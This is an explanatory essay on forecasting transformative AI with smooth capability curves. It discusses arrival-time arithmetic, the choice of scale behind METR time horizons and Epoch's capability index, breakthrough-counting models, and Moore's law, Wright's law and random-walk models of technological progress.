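# Modelling technological progress as a smooth function of time to forecast transformative AI

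## What does it mean to treat progress as a smooth function of time?

Many AI forecasts treat technological progress as a smooth curve. A forecaster picks a measure of how capable the best AI systems are, plots it over time, and estimates how far it must rise to reach transformative AI, how fast it is rising, and whether that rate is increasing. Together, these estimates give a date. This approach is older than AI forecasting. Chip makers planned around one such curve, Moore's law, for decades.

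Forecasters most want to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) brought the term into use in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it describes. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Much impressive technology doesn't meet that standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example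 of mass surveillance, which could permanently change how governments suppress dissent but would still fall far short.

Transformative AI is hard to forecast directly because nobody can measure its current level, and its effects may come long after the technology itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. Forecasters therefore use narrower milestones that they can check. A popular one is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a model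 is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%.

Forecasting platforms need criteria that a judge can apply, so they use narrower targets. Sarma and colleagues point out that such targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier. The choice of target can matter more than anything else in a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

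### Distance, rate and arrival time

Write C(t) for the capability measure, a number assigned to the best technology at time t, and C* for the level that counts as the milestone. The distance still to go is

D(t) = C* − C(t).

The rate of progress is the first derivative of C, the number of points gained per year. The acceleration is the second derivative, the change in that rate per year. The arrival time T is the first moment at which C(t) reaches C*. If the rate today is v and the acceleration is a constant a, then the ground covered by time T is vT + ½aT², and setting this equal to today's distance D gives

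T = (−v + √(v² + 2aD)) / a,

or simply D/v when a is zero.

Suppose the level today is 40, the milestone is 100 and the rate is 10 points a year. The distance is 60.

| Acceleration (points a year, per year) | Level after 3 years | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 92.5 | about 3.3 years |
| 0 | 70 | 6 years |
| −0.8 | 66.4 | 10 years |
| −1 | 65.5 | never |

In the last row, the rate falls to zero after ten years and progress stops at a level of 90, so a positive rate today does not guarantee that the milestone will ever be reached. After three years of observation, the bottom two rows differ by less than a point, which a noisy measure could easily hide, yet only the upper of the two reaches the milestone, in a decade.

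The arithmetic also assumes that C* stays fixed. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, argues that for some problems it doesn't, because people discover the full size of the task only by solving parts of it. Its main example is the self-driving car. Sixteen years after a promising government-sponsored race in 2007, driverless cars had covered millions of miles but still met situations nobody had listed in advance, such as wet concrete, which one car drove into. If the milestone in the example above recedes by 4 points a year while capability gains 10, the gap closes at 6 points a year, and the steady case takes ten years instead of six. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing a checkable milestone beforehand, but may find on reaching it that it wasn't what mattered.

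All of this assumes that C has derivatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the growth of AI capability with the growth of society's means of controlling it. The paper says this comparison makes sense only if each quantity has a fixed definition and a differentiable curve is a fair approximation over the period considered. It concedes that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A single number also hides how much a model's ability varies between tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that the same model can exceed experts on one task and fail at a neighbouring one. Acceleration in particular depends on the scale chosen.

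### Continuous, differentiable, gradual, predictable

People who call AI progress smooth may be making any of four claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

The weakest assumption is that progress is continuous, meaning that the curve has no jumps and passes through every level between 40 and 100 on its way from one to the other. A stronger assumption is that progress is differentiable, meaning that the curve also has a definite slope, or rate of progress, at every moment. One curve fitted by the research group Epoch AI is continuous but not differentiable. Epoch maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models. To test whether progress had sped up, its analysts fitted two straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and forced the lines to meet. In the best fit, the lines met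 at 8 April 2024, and the slope was about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The curve has a corner there, so the rate at that point has no single value, and the acceleration is zero everywhere else. Someone who accepts this model can say that progress sped up, and by how much, but can't give an acceleration in points per year per year.

Gradualness is a different matter again, because it concerns speed. Take the S-shaped logistic curve

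C(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−kt)),

which rises from near 0 to near 100 and passes 50 at t = 0. It is as smooth as a curve can be; one can differentiate it as many times as one likes. The climb from 10 to 90 takes about 4.4/k years. With k = 1 that is 4.4 years. With k = 100 it is sixteen days. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* makes the same point about the debate over AI "takeoff", the passage from early AI to superintelligent systems: even the most abrupt scenario can be modelled as a continuous function, so continuity in the mathematical sense is not what the two sides disagree about. They mostly disagree about whether capability will stay near the line that past progress suggests.

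The vocabulary of that debate has added to the confusion, because for years people used "slow takeoff" to mean a continuous one. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time, since AI would contribute to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously until late.

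Continuity still has practical value, though less than its defenders sometimes suggest. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, overseers of a continuous process can notice a critical variable rising faster and slow down or halt the process, which they can't do with a true jump. This is true, but the benefit also depends on the curve being gradual. Overseers who need a month to react gain very little from a logistic curve with k = 100.

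Progress can be smooth, and even slow, without being predictable. The lower part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so early data give almost no indication of where the ceiling lies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again guessed too low, and AI experts guessed lower still. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* looks at much the same history and concludes that the trend is steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it. The two accounts are compatible, because a trend can look steady in hindsight even if forecasters misjudged its slope. But institutions need to know the slope in advance to plan for it, so the conclusion that they can plan requires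 a good forecasting record as well as a steady trend.

### The staircase of releases

The highest score among available AI models stays constant until a company releases a better model, and then it jumps, so observed progress is not strictly continuous. Epoch AI lists thirteen reasoning models (models trained to work through problems step by step before answering) that set a new record on the ECI when they came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. Successive records were 0.3 to 6 points apart and came 16 to 104 days apart.

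The record score rises in steps, so its rate of change is zero on almost every day and infinite on the twelve days when it jumps. Averaged over a few weeks, the rate still varies widely. Sarma and colleagues note that four laboratories released leading models within 25 days, between 17 November and 11 December 2025. On Epoch AI's scores, the record rose by 4.8 points in that time, a pace of about 70 points a year, but it did not rise at all in the nine weeks after 9 June 2026. A straight line fitted to all thirteen records climbs 14 points a year, and every record lies within about 2.2 points of it, or about eight weeks' progress at that pace.

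So the smooth curve is an idealisation, much as a demographer's population curve ignores the fact that people are born one at a time. It gives a rate that does not depend on which week the forecaster looks. It also represents progress that outsiders cannot see, since research and training continue between releases but the public record shows the results only when a company chooses to release them. And it lets forecasters convert points into time. By mid-August 2026 the fitted line stood at 164.5 and the actual record at 162.5. The record had not risen for nine weeks, and it was two points below the line, equal to seven weeks' progress. That shortfall was well within the range where Epoch AI expects the next record-setting model to fall. Neither the pause nor the shortfall is evidence of a slowdown.

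Treating progress as smooth works for forecasts on a scale of years, but not weeks. Whether a milestone falls in March or May depends on release schedules, and sometimes on when evaluators test the models. METR has limited capacity, so it measures some models well after their release and skips others, which leaves gaps in its record of progress.

### Counting breakthroughs instead

One could also count the breakthroughs that remain instead of fitting a smooth curve. In *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, a series of posts on how to organise safety work before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, Cameron Berg (2022) thinks it a mistake to ask oneself directly how many years away AGI is. The post on timelines, *Question 5*, replaces that question with three easier ones: how many major breakthroughs remain before AGI, whether each breakthrough on average makes the next one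 come sooner, later, or neither, and how long it will be until the next one. Berg defines a major breakthrough as a discovery that shifts the basic paradigm of the field. Past candidates include deep learning, Q-learning (a method of learning from reward) and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Berg's example is a man called Bob, who expects two more breakthroughs, thinks that they will speed each other up, and puts the first less than three years away. There are three gaps to cross: from now to the first breakthrough, from there to the second, and from the second to AGI. Each is shorter than the one before, so Bob's timeline must come in under nine years, and Berg puts its mean at about six. In general, if the first gap is g and each later gap is r times the previous one, n breakthroughs give

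T = g(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ).

Setting g = 3 and n = 2 gives 9 years if the gaps are equal (r = 1), 5.9 years if they shrink with r = 0.6, and more than 14 years if they grow with r = 1.5.

The forecast date depends mostly on r, as Berg acknowledges, and the post offers an analogy for each possibility without choosing between them. A sudoku gets easier as the grid fills up, chess gets harder after the opening, and a goal in a football match is no easier to score late than early. Berg sees no fourth option, and there is none if r is an average, but the same average can produce different dates. Gaps of 3, 1.5 and 3 years add up to 7.5 years, while gaps of 3, 6 and 3 years add up to 12, even though the speeding up and slowing down cancel out in both series.

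A more damaging objection came from a reader in the comments, who called it "Zeno's breakthrough". Imagine that discoveries arrive faster and faster, but that each adds half as much knowledge as the one before:

| Discovery | Date | Gap since the last | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
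| 4 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.20 | 1/16 | 0.31 |

In this example, breakthroughs come at an accelerating rate even though knowledge grows more and more slowly. Total knowledge never reaches 2 units, so if AGI requires 2 units, it never arrives, however many discoveries are made.

Berg replied that an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit hardly counts as a breakthrough. The commenter answered that this only delays the problem. If the bar is a sixteenth, the count accelerates through all five discoveries in the table and then stops abruptly at the sixth, which adds a thirty-second. Observers then either announce a plateau or decide that a thirty-second should count too, and draw another accelerating chart. The commenter added that halving just keeps the arithmetic simple, and that the same thing happens more gradually if each discovery is 99% as large as the last. That is true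 in the long run, since the total then stays below 100 units. But in that case knowledge does accelerate for roughly the first hundred discoveries, so it would be a long time before someone who inferred acceleration from the count was wrong.

The objection holds against counting breakthroughs as a measure of distance, because a count leaves out their size and so discards the information that would reveal a slowdown. A capability measure keeps that information, which is a good reason to prefer the curve, but the curve may still depend on breakthroughs. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models recent progress as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning that developers later trained into it, and treats METR's exponential trend as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving to sustain it. Under that model, exponential growth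 ends if the breakthroughs stop. A forecaster who extends the curve is therefore still making a guess about Berg's questions, but an unstated one.

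## On which scales do rates and accelerations mean something?

A capability measure ranks AI systems, but measuring a rate of progress requires more than a ranking. Finishing positions in a race show who beat whom, but not whether the third runner finished one second or ten minutes behind the second. To say that progress is speeding up, a forecaster needs a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of progress, and it is far from obvious that any measure of AI capability provides one.

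Suppose the best models' time horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every four months. The table shows this horizon on three scales: minutes, the base-2 logarithm of minutes (the number of doublings since one minute), and the logarithm of that logarithm.

| Month | Minutes | log₂ minutes | log₂ log₂ minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 32 | 5 | 2.32 |
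| 16 | 64 | 6 | 2.58 |

All three columns describe the same models on the same dates. In minutes, the gains are 4, 8, 16 and 32, so progress accelerates, as it would in hours. In log minutes, every gain is 1, so progress is steady. On the last scale, the gains shrink from 0.58 to 0.26, so progress decelerates.

The choice of scale also changes the forecast. A straight line through the last two points reaches 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, after another 120 months on the first scale, 16 on the second and 11 on the third.

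In general, let C be the old measure and G = g(C) the new one, where g is any smooth function that always increases. Then

G′ = g′(C) · C′

G″ = g′(C) · C″ + g″(C) · (C′)².

The first term of G″ has the same sign as the old acceleration, C″. The second has the same sign as g″, which is positive if g curves upwards and negative if it curves downwards. If g curves strongly enough, the second term outweighs the first. A forecaster can even turn any continuously rising record into a straight line by relabelling each level with the date on which the technology first reached it.

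Some facts are the same on every such scale, including which of two models is better, when the record passes a given level, and how many months apart two companies reach that level. Ratios of rates and the sign of acceleration stay the same only under a linear rescaling, which multiplies every value by a positive constant and adds another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A rate such as 14 points a year has no meaning until someone fixes the size of a point.

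The record of the best AI so far is especially hard to interpret because it only goes up. Its slow and fast years cover different parts of the scale, so comparing them requires assuming that a point high on the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Comparing two companies' progress through the same levels doesn't require this assumption.

### How METR computes a time horizon

To measure the length of most of its tasks, METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it pays to work as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these people work in the same computing environment as the AI agents and may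 search the web. They may not use AI assistants, except on the machine learning research tasks from a suite called RE-Bench.

Each AI then attempts each task, normally six times. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

p(t) = σ(α − β log₂ t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how steeply its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Since σ(0) = ½, this happens when α = β log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The 80% horizon for the same curve is about 26 minutes.

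The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a model that gets better at tasks it can rarely do may end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges. The improvement flattens the curve, which lowers the predicted success rates on easier tasks. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

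METR's fit uses the logarithm of time, but this does not seem to be what makes its trend exponential. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post criticising the chart, argues that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend. A different curve moves the crossing point somewhat, but the result is still a number of minutes of human work. The arbitrary step comes later, when people look at those minutes on a logarithmic axis and treat every doubling as the same amount of progress.

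### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible increasing curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. They estimated the curve's shape from the data and used the same curve for all the AIs. If every doubling of human time added the same amount of difficulty, f would be a straight line.

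The curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes people is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if ability grew steadily, someone tracking only the horizon would see it speed up through the flat stretch and then slow down again.

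On families of related tasks held out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's models also predicted results better than a baseline close to METR's method, by all twelve scores computed. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the re-estimated horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the two methods give nearly the same results.

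Despite this problem, another result in the paper largely supports METR's chart. The new model also estimates each AI's ability directly, as α. After a linear rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the re-estimated horizons do, because METR's fit uses an AI's results on every task and one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's chart may therefore be a good plot of ability with a mislabelled axis. Its slope and bends are informative, but the number of minutes at any given point is less trustworthy, particularly between 2 and 30 minutes.

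The two may not go on matching. METR's tasks currently stop at about 30 hours of human work, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could turn flat or steep beyond that. Good long tasks are also scarce. The expansion that METR (2026) describes raised the number of tasks in the current suite estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts only five with measured lengths. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that measuring these capabilities is also becoming harder.

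### How much do errors in the human times matter?

Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given. METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known, although that length may come from only a few successful attempts or, where nobody succeeded, from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, carried that uncertainty through to the results.

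The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's testers also lack the background a regular employee would have, so they probably take longer on each task, which would overstate the horizons.

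The difference between these two results follows from the rescaling argument. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and on a logarithmic scale the whole trend moves up or down without changing its slope. The error still changes the forecast date of any milestone stated in human hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, that date would move about five months earlier or later.

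The slope changes only if the error depends on task length, and even then it doesn't change much. There are eight doublings between 4 and 1,024 minutes. If METR's times were correct at 4 minutes but half the true value at 1,024, the true range would span nine doublings, and a doubling time of 4 months would become about 3.6 months.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias of this kind. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished sooner than its other testers, making the long tasks look shorter than they should. Correcting for this would shorten the doubling time. An error confined to the longest tasks distorts only the recent end of the trend, so it could also produce a false acceleration or hide a real one.

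Errors in the analysis can do the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. That is only about a third of a doubling, but the effect was largest at the end of the record, where forecasters look for a change of pace.

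### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI involves no human times. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks and uses models tested on several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Its central formula is

success probability = σ(a(θ − b)),

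where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% on average when θ = b. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. A gain of ten percentage points therefore represents a different amount of progress on each benchmark, and more progress near the top or bottom of either one than in the middle.

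The logistic function determines what counts as an equal step. Write p for the success probability and rearrange the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. One more point of θ always raises it by *a*, whether the model starts at 100 or at 150. Each point multiplies the odds by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and by about 1.08 on WeirdML. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This is true in the sense that equal gains in θ multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor.

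The benchmark scores do not force anyone to measure capability this way. Define a new capability φ = e^θ and a new difficulty d = e^b, and the formula becomes

p = φ^a / (φ^a + d^a).

The version in φ makes the same prediction as the version in θ for every AI model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one over the other. Yet steady progress in θ is exponential growth in φ. Convenience is a fair reason to prefer θ, since differences are easier to work with than ratios.

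Given Epoch AI's logistic form in θ, the scores fix the scale up to a linear change. Epoch AI sets the rest by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The claim that progress went from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024 therefore means that it became 1.9 times as fast. The two rates mean nothing separately, because the size of a point depends on the two assigned values. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting such accelerations as one use of the index.

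How far to trust the ratio depends on whether real benchmarks follow logistic curves. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that designers may pack a benchmark with tasks of about the same difficulty, so that ten points gained early and ten gained late reflect very different progress. The ECI handles one such cluster well by giving the benchmark a steep slope, but it can't handle two. If half the questions are easy and half are extremely hard, models will stay near 50% for a long time, and a logistic curve has no plateau in the middle. Epoch AI also refits everything when new results come in, so old scores can shift slightly, which can change a measured acceleration.

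When the index launched, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the recent reasoning models' gain of 14 points a year equals a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the four months in the example above. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are less independent than they look, because both convert success rates into capability with a logistic curve and both plot as a straight line over time when the horizon grows exponentially.

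### What could anchor the scale?

A forecaster who finds log-odds too arbitrary can measure capability by a quantity outside the tests. Nguyen and Fithian describe a general method for this, called "capability anchoring". The forecaster estimates how hard each task is for AI, finds how that difficulty varies with the outside quantity, and expresses a model's capability as the value of that quantity at which the model succeeds half the time.

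The time a task takes people is the obvious candidate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises it as a common measure for very different kinds of task, in a field that often lacks a good vertical axis. Hours also have a true zero and mean something to people outside the field. But an hour of human work is not equally hard for AI in every domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar trends in several kinds of work, though METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. On video understanding, METR found little relation between how long a task takes people and whether an AI succeeds at it.

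Measuring tasks in human time also leaves open how reliably an AI must complete them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the 50% threshold with a human baseline and defines the horizon as the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. The comparison is attractive because people also fail at some long tasks, but the resulting scale is unstable. The horizon is the point where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves fall at nearly the same pace as tasks get longer, a small improvement moves the crossing a long way. Once the AI is better at every length, the curves no longer cross, so one model could have a horizon of ten hours and its successor an infinite one.

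Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. It measures capability by the computation needed to produce it. If better methods let a developer match an old model with a tenth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. To establish this, an analyst only has to judge that the two models are equally capable, and rescaling capability doesn't change that judgement. In practice, models that are equal on one benchmark are often unequal on another. It is also hard to say how much computation 2020 methods would need to match a 2026 model, or whether any amount would be enough. And a tenfold increase in effective compute may add more capability at one level than at another, in which case steady growth in effective compute is weak evidence about whether capability is accelerating.

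Money comes closest to measuring the effects that define transformative AI. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests looking at economic impact, willingness to pay or investment, which it describes as slower and harder to measure than benchmarks but generally more meaningful. Amounts of money can also be meaningfully added, unlike benchmark points. But revenue can grow for years after capability stops improving, as more firms adopt the technology, and it can fall while capability improves, if competition cuts prices. Money is therefore a good scale for AI's economic consequences but a poor one for determining when the technology that causes them is developed.

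The remaining candidate is past progress itself. An analyst can describe a gain as "two years of progress at the earlier rate", which needs no unit of capability. For levels that AI has already reached, this works on any scale because it uses only dates. For a level above the old record, the analyst has to extend the old curve, so the answer again depends on the scale. Suppose that in month 16 of the opening example the horizon had jumped overnight from 64 to 1,024 minutes. If the analyst extends the last four months' trend in a straight line, the jump equals ten years of progress on a scale of minutes, sixteen months on a scale of log minutes, and eleven months on the log-log scale.

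Anthropic has adopted this anchor in its safety policy. Part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is that capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In November, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. The public version of METR's report centres on an ECI-type index and other estimates (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

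A ratio of rates is the right form for such a threshold because it doesn't depend on the size of a point. But it works only if points gained since October 2025 represent as much progress as earlier ones. If they represented half as much, a measured doubling of the pace would be no acceleration. One check is whether a doubling of the time horizon still corresponds to about five ECI points or now corresponds to closer to ten. That requires reliable horizons for the newest models, but METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, in the same update as its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

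## Why would many separate inventions add up to a smooth curve?

Inventions arrive separately and unpredictably, yet measures such as the ECI have followed fairly straight lines for years. The simplest explanation is averaging. Suppose small advances arrive independently and at random, 100 a year on average, and each adds one unit to a capability measure. The number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 100, the standard deviation is 10, so yearly progress varies by about 10%. If only one advance arrived per year on average, the standard deviation would be 1, or 100% of the mean. More than a third of years would then have no progress, and about a quarter would have at least twice the average.

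In general, if a period contains N advances on average, progress varies by a fraction 1/√N of its average, so the length of the period matters as much as the pace of invention. For example, progress in a technology with one advance a year varies as little from century to century as progress in a technology with 100 advances a year varies from year to year.

This works only if no advance is much bigger than the others. Suppose that 99 of the yearly advances still add one unit each, but the remaining one, also arriving at random, adds 100. Progress now averages 199 units a year, with a standard deviation of about 100 units, or 50% of the average. That is as uneven as progress from only four equal advances a year, although there are still 100.

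Averaging smooths progress even less under some distributions of the advances' sizes. If the share of advances larger than s falls in proportion to 1/s^1.5, the variance is infinite, and having 100 times as many advances makes progress only about 4.6 times steadier, compared with ten times if all advances were the same size. Averaging also fails if the advances are not independent. A chip shortage slows every project at once, and a new research tool may speed them all up.

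### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time t:

cost = B·e^(−mt).

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on x, the total number built so far:

cost = B·x^(−w).

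If w is 1/3, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 21%. Wright had in mind workers getting better at making the same aeroplane. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he did not consider new designs, so applying his law to invention in general extends it beyond the case he had in mind.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They also tested four alternatives, which used annual production, lagged cumulative production by a year, or combined two predictors. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

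Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between the laws. Under the fitted error model, a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and a twenty-year forecast by about 3. One law that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

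The two laws perform similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then substituting for t turns Moore's law into Wright's law with w = m/g. The economist Devendra Sahal noticed this decades earlier, and the relation held closely in the data of Nagy and colleagues. If costs fall 10% a year (m = 0.10) and production grows at g = 0.30, then w is 1/3, and both laws give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that rate.

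Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production doesn't grow at a steady rate. If production growth drops to g = 0.12, costs still fall by 10% a year under Moore's law but by only 4% under Wright's law. These records include few large drops in production, so they offer little evidence about which law would hold in a slump.

The same ambiguity affects any AI trend plotted against time, because the inputs to AI have also grown over time. Chip factories, research budgets and trained staff take time to build up, so these inputs change more smoothly than the discoveries they support. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a capability measure. Capability then rises by 4.8 points a year if spending triples annually, but by only 1.8 points if spending grows by 50% a year. A straight line against time may therefore reflect steady growth in investment, and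 would bend if that growth sped up or slowed down.

### Treating progress as a random walk

Exponential laws give a central forecast but not the likely size of its error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how that error should grow. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. They model it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

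Every year, log cost changes by a fixed drift μ, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock n(t) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Many earlier studies had fitted a straight line to log cost and treated each departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, a shock is permanent, and later progress continues from the new level. In mid-August 2026, for example, the ECI record stood two points below its fitted line. A forecaster using the line would expect the record to catch up, while one using a random walk would expect it to stay two points behind, which would delay every later milestone by about seven weeks.

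To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (error in the estimated drift) + (sum of the next τ shocks).

An average of m shocks has variance σ²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the first term contributes σ²τ²/m. The second contributes σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

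variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The table gives the corresponding standard deviation, in multiples of σ.

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 years of changes (m = 5) | 20 years of changes (m = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the record m. When a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, as AI forecasts often do, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the drift. A short record also gives a poor estimate of σ, which doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated variance when m = 5.

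Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The shocks were evidently not independent, and a good year tended to follow a good year. The revised model therefore carries part of each shock over into the next year:

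y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1).

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the errors, so the overall size was expected to match, but this did not guarantee that one parameter would fit all twenty horizons. Estimating θ separately for each technology gave a much lower average, about 0.25, and they leave open whether the model is correctly specified.

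Errors also shrank as m increased from 4 to 16 years, and Farmer and Lafond found a similar pattern up to 35 years, though only five technologies had records long enough for that. This is good evidence that drifts are fairly stable, since old data would have made the forecasts worse if drifts changed often. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

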